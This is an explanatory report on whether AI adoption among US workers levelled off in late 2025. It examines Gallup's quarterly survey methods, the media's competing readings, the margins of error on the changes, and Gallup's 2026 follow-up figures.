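# Is AI Adoption at Work Leveling Off in the United States? Gallup's Fourth-Quarter 2025 Survey and Later Evidence

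## What Gallup measured and what it reported in January 2026

In the second quarter of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the polling company Gallup began asking employees in the United States how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The share who used it at least a few times a year rose from 21% in that first survey to 45% in August 2025. It then rose to only 46% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to figures Gallup published in January 2026. Between the August and fourth-quarter surveys, the share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 23% to 26%, and the share who used it every day rose from 10% to 12%.

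Accounts of these results differed. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Gallup's own release, put the increase in the title but called the total "flat" and said that overall adoption "appears to be slowing". TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* led with the flat total, while a hospital trade publication reported, also accurately, that all the measures were up. The underlying question was whether AI use at work was running out of new users at a little under half the workforce. Later surveys have partly answered it. By August 2026, the three figures had reached 53%, 32% and 16%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running page on the subject. The total therefore did not stop at 46%, but it is still unclear whether growth paused, slowed or changed in kind.

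### How Gallup produces the figures

The respondents belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults that the company started in 2004. People cannot volunteer for the panel. Gallup invites them after contacting households at random, using landline and cellphone numbers or postal addresses. Those who join by mail need a personal, single-use code, which helps to keep out professional survey takers and bots. An open online panel lacks that protection and may also attract people who like new software, which would skew a survey about AI.

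Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but most people do not join. In its answers to common questions about the panel, Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey, open for a week, at about 40%. At those rates, about four of every hundred people invited answer a given survey. Gallup pays members a few dollars for most surveys. People under 30, people with a high school education or less, and Black and Hispanic members leave the panel at higher rates than others.

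Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others so that the sample resembles the country. It matches gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region to the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey. The published list of targets does not include occupation or industry, and no government table exists for ease with technology. Gallup runs the AI surveys only on the web, although it can reach panel members without internet access by mail or telephone for other work. If the people who stay in a panel and answer online are somewhat more comfortable with computers than their coworkers, the 46% figure is too high. But that bias would have been about the same in August and November, so it would affect the 46% figure more than the change between the two surveys.

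For the fourth quarter, Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed adults between October 30 and November 13, 2025. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, an Associated Press story on the results, gave the margin of sampling error as plus or minus one percentage point. Respondents worked full or part time for organizations, which seems to exclude the self-employed. The third-quarter survey had 23,068 respondents and ran from August 5 to 19. Each survey therefore covered about two weeks, and the two were less than three months apart.

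### The question and the missing five points

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), by an economist at Gallup and Arizona State University, gives the survey question as "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role". Respondents first read a definition of AI, which covers any case where a computer does, or improves, work that people usually do. They then choose one of seven answers. The first four are daily and a few times a week, month or year, and the other three are once a year, less often than that, and never.

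Gallup groups employees by these answers. *Total users* pick any of the first four, meaning they use AI in their role at least a few times a year. *Frequent users* use it at least a few times a week, including *daily users*, who use it every day. The remaining total users, who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year, are *occasional users*. They made up 20% of employees in the fourth quarter (46% total users minus 26% frequent users).

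Kemp's release also reported that 49% of employees "never" use AI in their role. Another 46% are total users, meaning they use it at least a few times a year. The remaining five points are probably employees who answered "once a year" or "less often than once a year", since Gallup's definitions put those answers in neither group. Neither Kemp nor Makridis breaks the remainder down. It could be about four to six points because Gallup rounds both shares to whole numbers, and it may include a few people who skipped the question.

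A small group of employees falls between Gallup's total users and the 49% who never use AI, which can confuse readers. Someone who tried a chatbot once last spring belongs to this group. A Fortune (2026) report on Gallup's next survey correctly described everyone outside the total, about half of employees, as using AI "only once a year or not at all". Makridis codes all three of the lowest answers as "never", so the word covers more people in that paper than in Gallup's releases. A person who moves from using AI once a year to a few times a year enters the total as a new user without being new to AI.

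### The trend up to the fourth quarter

Gallup's published figures give the following series, in percent of all employees. The last column is a calculation from the rounded figures.

| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | Frequent users per 100 total users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21 | 11 | 4 | 52 |
| Q2 2024 | – | about 10 | 4 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 48 |
| Q3 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 | 51 |
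| Q4 2025 | 46 | 26 | 12 | 57 |

The 2023 daily figure comes from a Gallup chart that The Decoder reproduced. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* covers the second quarter of 2025 and the daily share a year earlier, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* covers the third quarter. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reported the 46% for the fourth quarter, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* confirmed it after the next survey.

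The rows are unevenly spaced because Gallup asked about AI once a year, in the second quarter, until 2025, and has asked every quarter since. Readers of the January 2026 release therefore had only two quarter-to-quarter changes to compare, a five-point rise in the third quarter and a one-point rise in the fourth. Over the two years before those quarters, total use rose 19 points, or about 2.4 points a quarter on average. The third-quarter rise was unusually large compared with that average and the fourth-quarter rise unusually small, but together they add up to six points in half a year, slightly faster than the earlier pace.

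AI use had also appeared flat in 2024. Den Houter's *AI in the Workplace* reported that nearly seven in ten employees in Gallup's 2024 survey never used AI and one in ten used it weekly, both essentially unchanged from 2023. A year later, total use was at 40%. The 2024 lull may partly reflect the choice of measure, however. In Makridis's data, limited to workers aged 20 to 65, the combined share of frequent and occasional users rose from 19.4% in 2023 to 28.1% in 2024, and occasional use accounted for 6.3 of those 8.7 points. The two accounts can both be right if many of the new occasional users had already been using AI about once a year, and so had not been counted as never using it.

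Makridis also reports the late 2025 figures to one decimal place. Between the third and fourth quarters, frequent use in that sample rose from 22.3% to 25.0%, while occasional use fell from 20.7% to 18.8%. The total rose from 43.0% to 43.8%, which could reasonably be described as either "flat" or "up". These figures are based on fewer people than the releases suggest, since Makridis counts roughly 10,000 answers to the AI questions each quarter.

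Changes in total use varied by industry. Between the two surveys, it rose from 58% to 64% in finance, from 57% to 62% in professional services, from 37% to 41% in healthcare and from 38% to 41% in manufacturing. Technology gained one point, to 77%, and retail stayed at 33%. The first four gains are surprisingly large given that the national total rose by only one point. Either employees in other industries reported, on average, the same use or less, or some of the industry changes were due to chance, which can easily happen in samples much smaller than the national one.

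### Breadth, depth and plateau

AI use in a workforce can grow in breadth, depth or both. *Breadth* is the share of workers who use AI at all, which economists call the extensive margin. *Depth* is how much those workers use it, which economists call the intensive margin. Gallup's total measures breadth, counting anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year.

Frequent use, often taken as a measure of depth, also depends on how many people use AI at all. If total use doubles and the new users have the same habits as the old ones, frequent use doubles too, though the average user uses AI no more often than before. A better measure of depth is the number of frequent users per hundred total users, shown in the last column of the table. This ratio was 52 in 2023 and 48 in the second quarter of 2025, so frequent use grew over those two years because there were more users. The ratio then rose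 to 51 in the third quarter and 57 in the fourth. Had it stayed at 51 in the fourth quarter, the one-point rise in total use would have added only about half a point to frequent use, but Gallup found a three-point increase. Rounding makes each ratio uncertain by a point or two, and by more for 2023, when the shares were small, but the fourth-quarter rise is too large for rounding to explain.

The dispute centers on the word *plateau*, which means a lasting end to growth in a measure. Suppose a company surveys its staff every quarter about a new tool and finds that 20% use it, then 30%, then 36%. Use has reached a plateau if the next three surveys all show 36%, but growth has only slowed if they show 39%, 41% and 42%. Nobody could tell from the first three surveys which would follow. A single flat quarter does not establish a plateau either, because growth can resume, as in 20%, 30%, 30% and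 38%. Some slowing is inevitable, since a share cannot exceed 100%.

Each measure can also level off on its own. Total use could stop growing while frequent use kept rising, as occasional users became frequent ones. Because frequent users are part of the total, frequent use could rise by at most 20 percentage points if total use stayed at its level at the end of 2025. That was the share of occasional users at the time.

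### What the question leaves out

Gallup defines AI broadly. The definition arguably covers spam filters and programs that plan delivery routes, but such software affects a worker's answer only if the worker thinks of it as AI. Many probably do not. A warehouse employee may sincerely answer "never" even though a machine-learning system sets their shifts and routes. The survey would then understate how many people work with AI in some form.

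People's recognition of AI can also change over time, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace and wellbeing, told HR Brew (2025) that AI writing and editing tools had "come more to the forefront in people's minds" over the previous year. Some of the growth since 2023 may therefore come from people noticing, or learning to name, what their software already did, and Gallup's figures don't distinguish this from new use. Use could also grow in a quarter when reported use stays flat, if AI features reached more people through products they already had and those people didn't think to report them.

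Gallup counts AI use that the employer doesn't know about, as long as the worker reports it. O'Brien and Sanders describe Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on a personal phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions, though the store did not ask for this. Gallup would count a worker like him as a daily user. A separate question measures *organizational integration*, the share of employees who say their employer has integrated AI tools. That share was 38% in the fourth quarter, up from 37% in the third. Since 46% of employees were total users, at least 8% were using AI at work without reporting that their employer had adopted it. Some of them did not know whether it had, as was true of 21% of all employees.

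The answers also show only how often people use AI, not how much. "Daily," the most frequent option, covers both a person who asks a chatbot to fix one email each morning and a programmer who hands most of the day's work to an AI system. If the first person began using AI as heavily as the second, Gallup's figures would not change. The amount of AI use among people who already used it daily could therefore have grown by more than the two-point rise in daily use suggests.

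## Three readings of the same release

Some readers of Gallup's January 2026 release concluded that AI adoption at work had leveled off, others that existing users were doing more with AI while few people joined them, and others that AI use was still spreading. They disagreed partly about what to call a one-point rise. But each conclusion also implies something about what would happen next and which workers accounted for the changes, and later data can test those implications.

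### Adoption has leveled off

TechRadar, a consumer technology site, put this view most plainly, reporting that the number of AI users was "actually flatlining" after "an initial burst of excitement" and that half of US workers never used AI in their role. In its headline, the site attributed the flatlining to Gallup, a stronger claim than Kemp's description of a flat quarter and slowing adoption. It also said in the headline that this was "definitely not the end just yet".

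The speed of the earlier growth strengthens TechRadar's case. About six weeks before the release, Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025) reported from Gallup's data that total use had climbed from 27% in the second quarter of 2024 to 45% in the third quarter of 2025, an average of 3.6 points a quarter. Another quarter at that pace would have brought the total to nearly 49%, but Gallup found 46%. A slowdown at this stage would also make sense, because the people most interested in a new tool usually try it first, and later growth has to come from workers with less interest in it or less use for it.

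TechRadar attributed the flat total to "a clear divide between deployment and actual usage". On this account, companies had brought in AI without working out what employees would do with it. If that were true, the lull would be hard to reverse, because giving more people access to AI would already have failed to get them to use it.

The Associated Press story by O'Brien and Sanders is describing technology workers when it says that adoption "could be starting to plateau after an explosive increase between 2024 and 2025", so it supports the same conclusion less than it seems to. The sentence begins with the share of those workers who use AI "daily or regularly", and TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* repeated the remark as a point about that sector. Even there, the remark fits only total use, because frequent use kept climbing. Since 77% of technology workers already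 used AI, a plateau among them would reveal little about the rest of the workforce, where adoption had much more room to grow.

### Companies that have AI and employees who use it

TechRadar described a divide between companies' deployment of AI and employees' use of it. For deployment, it cited Hitachi Vantara (2026), a company that sells data storage, which announced that 98% of organizations were "using, piloting or exploring AI". TechRadar compared this with Gallup's finding that 49% of employees never use AI, and suggested that companies "could be investing blindly".

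The 98% is a share of organizations, while the other figure is a share of employees. An insurer where 20 of 5,000 employees are testing a chatbot counts toward the 98%, as does one whose managers have only begun to look at products. If every employer were like the first insurer, all organizations would be using, piloting or exploring AI, but only 0.4% of employees would be using it.

The samples also differ. Hitachi Vantara's *State of Data Infrastructure Global Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,244 executives, managers and specialists responsible for data or information technology in 15 markets, only 307 of them in the United States or Canada. All worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees, while Gallup's respondents also include people who work for small employers. Hitachi Vantara cautioned that its sample might not represent organizations of every size.

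Gallup's figures don't show the divide that TechRadar described, since fewer employees said their organization had integrated AI (38%) than said they used it themselves (46%). If everyone who didn't know whether their organization had integrated AI worked for one that had, the share would rise to 59%, above the share of users. Gallup's data therefore can't rule out a divide, but they give no sign of one as wide as the gap between 98% and 46%.

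TechRadar also wrote that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return on their generative AI investments due to infrastructure gaps". The wording almost certainly comes from Hitachi Vantara's global report, which credited the 95% to "MIT research" and attributed the problem to inadequate infrastructure. Hitachi Vantara is a storage company, so it has an obvious interest in that explanation. The research is *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), written for Project NANDA, a group with roots at MIT that develops ways for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to work together. *The GenAI Divide* rejects the infrastructure explanation: "The core barrier to scaling is not infrastructure, regulation, or talent." It attributes the problem to AI tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to the work around them.

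The 95% also conflicts with Hitachi Vantara's own survey. The company classed 42% of organizations in the United States and Canada as "data-mature", meaning they manage their data well by its standards. Of these, 84% reported a measurable return on AI, as did 48% of the others, which comes to about 63% overall. People who run AI projects may be generous in judging them, and a measurable return may be small. The survey also covered AI in general and took place a few months later than the NANDA research. Still, these differences would have to be very large to reconcile 63% with 5%.

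Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They distinguished general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from AI tools made for a particular task. They reported that 60% of organizations had investigated a task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% appears to be all the other organizations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. Organizations had much more success with general-purpose chatbots, which 50% had piloted and 40% had implemented.

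The 5% is also imprecise. Rob Wiblin, in a critique for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, pointed out that it probably represents two or three of the 52 organizations interviewed. If three organizations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. This sample was not random, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that organizations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI might differ from those that declined. Success also depended on judgment, since users or executives had to have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin also objected that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent systems the report recommends.

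Makridis, the Gallup economist, took a milder view, writing that the 95% is not an estimate for all companies but that the drop between pilots and working systems does suggest many attempts to build AI into company workflows fail. That is about all the sample can support. It shows that some organizations struggled in early 2025 to get task-specific AI beyond a pilot, but not how common this was in the United States.

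A company's return on AI also doesn't measure how many of its employees use it. Someone who writes every report with a chatbot is a daily user in Gallup's survey, whether or not the employer's profits change. Challapally and colleagues found employees adopting AI ahead of their employers. As Fortune (2025) reported, workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. (The 90% refers to companies with at least some such workers, although a chart in the NANDA report labels it as a share of employees.) This pattern is the reverse of the divide TechRadar described. Poor returns could still slow adoption later, if disappointed companies stopped paying for AI, but they don't explain why Gallup's total barely moved between August and November 2025.

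### Use is deepening without spreading

Kemp gave more weight to what existing users were doing, writing that AI use "continues to deepen within certain segments of the workforce". *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls* (2026), an article on a regional news site in New York State, said more bluntly that overall adoption had "stopped growing", and that the contrast with growth in frequent use helped explain why AI could feel "both everywhere and nowhere at once".

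People who hold this view think a flat total is a poor measure of how important AI is becoming at work. Going from occasional to daily use may change an employee's job more than trying a chatbot for the first few times would.

The technology industry is the clearest example. In the fourth quarter, its total use rose from 76% to 77% and frequent use rose from 50% to 57%, so the share of occasional users fell from 26% to 20%. Kemp saw "signs of leveling" in the industry's total and attributed the gains mainly to people who were already using AI. Fewer than a quarter of technology workers did not use AI, so total use had little room to grow.

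Despite its headline, TechRadar expected much the same for the whole workforce, with existing users relying on AI more before many new ones joined. One reason to expect this is that someone who already uses a chatbot for email can easily try it on a spreadsheet, while someone who has never used one must first find a reason to start. Kemp noted that lack of usefulness was the most common barrier to individual use in Gallup's research.

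Kemp also pointed to a widening gap by rank. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, frequent use rose from 17% to 44% among leaders and from 9% to 23% among individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody. The gap grew from 8 percentage points to 21, although frequent use rose to about two and a half times its earlier level in both groups. Among employees who used AI at all, about 58% of individual contributors were frequent users, compared with 55% of managers and 64% of leaders. So the deepening reached well beyond senior staff, and Kemp reported that frequent use had risen at all three levels since the third quarter.

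Whether other industries resembled technology is less clear. Axios reported frequent use by industry for the third quarter, and Becker's Hospital Review and Kemp reported fourth-quarter figures for some of the same industries. The table shows both alongside total use, as percentages of each industry's employees. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Industry | Total users, Q3 to Q4 | Frequent users, Q3 to Q4 | Frequent users per 100 total users |
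|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 76 to 77 | 50 to 57 | 66 to 74 |
| Professional services | 57 to 62 | 30 to 36 | 53 to 58 |
| Healthcare | 37 to 41 | 21 to 25 | 57 to 61 |
| Retail | 33 to 33 | 18 to 19 | 55 to 58 |

Technology was the only industry where the share of employees who used AI often clearly rose while the share who used it at all did not. In professional services and healthcare, both shares rose by similar amounts, and in retail both hardly changed. Nationally, total use rose one point and frequent use rose three. These figures look like a milder version of what happened in technology, but they average over industries that were changing in quite different ways.

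### Adoption was still spreading

In *12% of American workers use artificial intelligence in their roles every day*, an article for the business news site Sherwood News, Jones reported that daily, frequent and total use all grew in the fourth quarter. Becker's Hospital Review, which covers healthcare, also reported that every measure rose. Neither treated the one-point rise in total use as a stall.

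Jones viewed the quarter in the context of the previous two and a half years, when daily use had tripled and both total and frequent use had more than doubled. Growth had varied a good deal from one survey to the next, so a small rise was not a strong reason to think it had ended. Jones acknowledged that the boom had not reached some professions, and reported that only 8% of employees in government and in community and social services used AI daily, compared with almost a third in technology.

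The best evidence that AI use was still spreading is that Kemp's two releases show it rising by three to six points in finance, professional services, healthcare and manufacturing. The increases in healthcare and manufacturing are especially relevant to the claim that AI had run out of new users. In both industries, Gallup's total still did not include well over half of employees, many of whom do work that a chatbot cannot easily help with. If use was still growing there, AI had not yet reached everyone willing to use it.

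Retail is the main counterexample, with total use unchanged at 33%. Kemp also drew a different conclusion from the two largest increases, which were in finance and professional services. Use in both was already above average, so their gains widened the gap with industries such as retail.

The gains in the four growing industries average 4.5 points, which is high given the small national rise. If those industries employed 35% of the workforce, an illustrative share, they would have raised the national total by about 1.6 points on their own. Total use among all other workers would then have fallen by nearly a point or, given Gallup's rounding, stayed level. Some of the gains could also be due to chance, since Kemp's release covers ten industries, and in groups of that size a few could appear to rise by several points even if nothing had changed. Focusing on the industries that rose overstates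 how much use spread, just as focusing on technology overstates the case that use was only deepening.

### The facts in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over the size of the fourth-quarter change. Saying that adoption had leveled off means treating the one-point rise as zero, while Jones and Becker treat it as growth. Gallup surveyed a sample, so the true change could have been somewhat larger or smaller than one point. If it could have been as large as the earlier rise of 3.6 points a quarter, the survey doesn't establish that growth slowed.

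The conclusions also lead to different expectations for 2026. If adoption had leveled off, total use should have stayed near 46%. If existing users were using AI more often but few others were starting, frequent use should have kept rising while total use barely moved. If AI was still spreading, both should have risen. Both had risen by August 2026, but that would also be consistent with a pause at the end of 2025.

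Between the third and fourth quarters, frequent users rose from 23% to 26% of employees and occasional users fell from 22% to 20%, but these figures don't show where the additional frequent users came from. The most obvious possibility is that one percent of employees started using AI occasionally while three percent went from occasional to frequent use. Another is that six percent started using AI, half of them frequently, while five percent who had used it occasionally stopped. In that case, no existing user would have begun using AI more often, and AI would have reached many new people even though the total barely changed. Finding out which happened requires following the same workers from one survey to the next, as Makridis did, rather than comparing separate snapshots of the workforce.

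It is also unclear how many non-users could still become users. Retail's 33% might be close to a limit set by the nature of the work, or retail might be following finance a few years behind. TechRadar's account suggests a limit, at least until companies find better uses for AI, while the gains in healthcare and manufacturing suggest a delay. The answer depends on why people don't use AI and on how many hold jobs, mostly desk jobs, in which current tools are useful.

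Finally, the flat quarter might be specific to Gallup's survey. Gallup counts anyone who uses AI even a few times a year, so it could miss a rise that a question about the past week would detect, or detect one that such a question would miss. Other surveys also asked American workers about AI during those months, including the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey run by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. If adoption stalled nationally in late 2025, their results should show it too.

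## Whether one flat quarter can show a plateau

When Kemp's release came out in January 2026, the case that adoption had stalled rested on two numbers, 45% in August 2025 and 46% in the fourth quarter. Gallup had surveyed about 23,000 people the first time and 22,000 the second, out of more than 100 million employees. Other samples of the same size would have given slightly different percentages, so the one-point rise could reflect a larger rise among all employees, or none.

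### The error in one survey

If exactly 46% of US employees used AI and Gallup picked 22,368 employees at random, the sample might contain 45.8% or 46.3% users by chance. The *standard error* is the typical size of the gap between the sample's share and the true share. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.33 percentage points here. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or 0.65 points. Pollsters call this distance the margin of error.

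Gallup's stated margin is 1.0 points rather than 0.65, mainly because of weighting. If a respondent from a group that rarely answers surveys counts as three people, the result depends more on who in that group happened to respond. The *design effect* is the number by which weighting and other departures from simple random sampling multiply the square of the standard error. A reprint of the January release, Kemp's *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* (2026), lists Gallup's design effects as 2.46 in the third quarter and 2.26 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter standard error is therefore about one and a half times as large as the simple formula suggests, or 0.50 points. Gallup's 22,368 respondents were as informative as about 9,900 people picked at random.

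### The error in a change

A change between two surveys is less certain than either result alone, because both results contain error. If the August figure was half a point too high and the fourth-quarter figure half a point too low, a true rise of two points would look like a rise of one. The errors can also cancel out, so the standard error of the change is less than the sum of the two standard errors. For independent surveys, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, √(0.514² + 0.501²), or 0.72 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 1.4 points.

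The one-point rise therefore has a 95% interval from −0.4 to +2.4 points, so total use may have fallen slightly, stayed level or risen by more than two points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true change in about 95 of every 100 comparisons. Ignoring the design effect would change the conclusion, because with simple random samples the interval would have been 0.1 to 1.9 points, just enough to establish a rise.

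Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A published 45% could be anything from 44.5% to 45.5%, and 46% could be 45.5% to 46.5%. The change in Gallup's samples could therefore have been anywhere from zero to two points, before accounting for sampling error. The extremes are unlikely, and the less rounded figures in Makridis, for employees aged 20 to 65, show a rise of 0.8 points. But that is a different sample, so the unrounded change behind Gallup's release could differ.

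Repeated respondents, by contrast, reduce the error in the measured change. The calculation above treats the surveys as independent, but both drew on the Gallup Panel, and Gallup sends some of its own studies to every member. If the August sample contains too many AI users and the same people answer again in November, both figures are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup data from 2024 and 2025, and about 70% of its respondents appear at least twice. Neither that paper nor Kemp gives the overlap between the August and fourth-quarter surveys.

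Makridis's data on how people moved between levels of use imply a correlation of about 0.6 between a person's answers in successive surveys. With that correlation, if 60% of respondents took part both times, the margin of error for the change would shrink from 1.4 to about 1.1 points, and the interval would run from −0.1 to +2.1. The interval would exclude zero only if roughly 80% took part both times.

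The number of answers may be a bigger problem. Makridis counts roughly 10,000 responses to the AI questions each quarter, fewer than half the respondents in Gallup's methods table. The narrower age range is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the published percentages also rest on about 10,000 answers, the margin of error for the change is 2.1 points and the interval runs from −1.1 to +3.1.

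### Which changes in 2025 were clear

The same calculation gives very different results for the other changes. The table uses Gallup's full sample sizes and design effects and does not adjust for any overlap between surveys. Its last column shows the widest range that rounding allows.

| Change | Reported rise, in points | 95% interval | Interval with the most extreme rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
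| Total use, Q3 to Q4 | 1 | −0.4 to 2.4 | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| Daily use, Q3 to Q4 | 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| Frequent use, Q3 to Q4 | 3 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Total use, Q2 to Q3 | 5 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |

Only the one-point rise in total use is compatible with no change. The two-point rise in daily use is much clearer evidence of change than its size suggests, because sampling error is smaller for shares near 10% than for shares near 50%. If each survey had 10,000 answers, the intervals for the last three changes would still lie above zero, but the interval for daily use would include zero if rounding had exaggerated the rise as much as possible.

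Changes within industries are much less certain. For an industry with 2,000 respondents in each survey, about a tenth of Gallup's sample, a change in total use would have a margin of error of nearly five points. The four-point gain in healthcare and the three-point gain in manufacturing would therefore be compatible with no growth. These gains are important to the argument that AI was still reaching new people, but each one alone offers it little support. The six-point gain in finance and the seven-point rise in frequent use in technology would exceed the margin of error. But with ten industries and several measures, one or two changes that large could still be due to chance.

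### A slowdown or a plateau

Gallup's survey was not precise enough to distinguish slow growth from no growth over a single quarter, so an interval that includes zero does not show that the true change was zero. If total use had been growing by one point a quarter, or four points a year, fewer than three in ten comparisons of this kind would have detected a clear rise.

The fourth-quarter survey was precise enough to test for fast growth. The interval for that quarter's change has an upper limit of 2.4 points, or 3.4 points with the most extreme rounding. Growth averaged 3.6 points a quarter between mid-2024 and August 2025, which is above both limits, so it had probably slowed from that pace. From the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, growth averaged about 2.7 points a quarter, which is just above the first limit but below the second. It is therefore reasonable to call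 the fourth quarter slow compared with the previous year, but the evidence is weaker that it was slow compared with the whole period since Gallup began asking.

Comparing the fourth quarter only with the third can exaggerate the slowdown, because any error in the August survey counts twice. If the August figure was one point too high, the true rises were four points and two, rather than five and one. The reported slowdown of four points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so some slowdown is likely. In the worst case, though, rounding could reduce it to two points, which is within the margin. Frequent use rose four points and then three, a difference well within the margin of error, so Kemp's description of the two increases as "on par" is fair.

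A single quarter without growth could not have established a plateau in January 2026, even if Gallup had measured AI use among all U.S. employees without error.

### Errors that a larger sample would not remove

Margins of error cover only sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in the sample. Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce further error or bias, and its own survey provides an example. The share of employees who said their organization had implemented AI fell from 44% in May 2025 to 37% in August, after Gallup added a "don't know" option, which 23% of employees chose. Kemp cautioned that the new results were not comparable with the old ones. The added option probably moved the result by far more than sampling error would. The question about employees' own AI use appears not to have changed in this way, since Bloom and Makridis give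 one wording for all the surveys from 2024 and 2025.

That question still relies on people's memory and judgment, because it asks how often they use AI without specifying a period. A worker who used a chatbot in March and again in June might reasonably answer "once a year" in August and "a few times a year" in November, and so be added to the total without having used AI again. Other workers will change their answers in the opposite direction. These changes would cancel out if they were equally common, but a small imbalance would be enough to create or hide a one-point change.

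Careless answers are probably a minor problem. Raynes's *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* describes a Gallup test from the fall of 2025 that checked 2,220 panel members for signs such as rushing or picking the same answer repeatedly. Seven ways of combining the checks flagged between 1.1% and 2.4% of respondents. Four of the seven answers about AI use count toward the 46% figure, so if 2% of people chose among the seven at random, they would raise it by only about 0.2 points. They would hardly affect the change between surveys if they were equally common in both. However, the test used a short survey on familiar subjects, so it may understate carelessness in longer ones.

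Changes in what people count as AI could matter more. If part of the summer's five-point rise came from people realizing that software they already used was AI, that source of growth could have run out by November. The total would then have flattened even if just as many people were starting to use AI as before.

A seasonal effect is also possible, and Gallup had no August-to-November change from an earlier year to compare with the one in 2025. Many teachers are away from their classrooms in early August, and some students are in summer jobs where AI is of little use. Both would tend to lower the August figure and make the later rise look larger. Other seasonal patterns could make it look smaller, and the Real-Time Population Survey recorded a dip in late 2024. Only several years of quarterly results would show whether AI use at work reliably grows more slowly in the fall.

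### The mismatch in Gallup's sector figures

Gallup's publications also give different figures for total AI use in the fourth quarter. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reported 43% among public-sector employees and 41% among private-sector employees. The figure for all employees must lie between these two, but Kemp reported 46%. If 15% of employees work in the public sector, which is roughly the actual share, the combined figure is about 41%. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap of nearly five points between results from the same quarter's survey.

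Nonprofit employees might be missing from both groups, since Makridis treats them as a separate category in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*. But if they were a tenth of the workforce, nearly nine in ten of them would have to use AI to bring the total to 46%. In that paper, their rate of frequent use is close to that of private-sector workers.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the sector figures leave out schools and colleges. According to Kemp, total use was 56% in K-12 education and 63% in higher education, compared with about 41% to 43% in government. If the public-sector figure included most of the country's teachers, it should be above 43%. But leaving out education could explain the whole gap only if education employed more than a quarter of all workers, and it employs far fewer.

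Differences in age range do not explain the discrepancy either. Makridis's 43.8% for employees aged 20 to 65 is closer to the sector figures but still above both. If people outside that range made up 8% of employees, about 71% of them would have to use AI to lift the total from 43.8% to 46%, which is very unlikely for a group of teenagers and people over 65.

The last possible explanation is how missing answers were treated. Makridis's scale of AI use combines "never" and "other" in one category, and counting people who gave no answer as non-users would lower every share. If those people made up a tenth of the sample, 46% would become about 41%. But frequent and occasional use should then fall by the same proportion. Instead, frequent use is 25% in the private sector and 26% nationally, while occasional use is 16% in the private sector and 20% nationally.

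Several of these differences may have combined, or the two releases may have used different weights. Gallup does not mention the discrepancy in its sector release, so it remains unexplained. The discrepancy affects the estimated level of AI use more than the trend, as long as Gallup calculates each series the same way every quarter. But mixing the series, for example by comparing the 45% for all employees in August with the 41% for private-sector employees in the fourth quarter, would produce a four-point fall that no Gallup series shows.

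## What Gallup's 2026 surveys found

Gallup's next survey ran from February 4 to 19, 2026, starting within a few weeks of the release that had prompted talk of a plateau. It covered 23,717 employees and put total use at 50%, up four percentage points from the fourth quarter. The result came out in April, and Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) called it "a new benchmark in Gallup's surveys." Until then, the flat fourth-quarter figure had been Gallup's latest for more than two months.

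Results for May and August followed. The table shows them as percentages of all employees, with the fourth quarter of 2025 for comparison.

| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | Rise in total use since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 46 | 26 | 12 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 50 | 28 | 13 | 4 |
| May 2026 | 52 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| August 2026 | 53 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

The August figures were still the newest in late November 2026. That month Gallup also published Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, in which frequent AI users reported spending less time searching and writing since they began using it.

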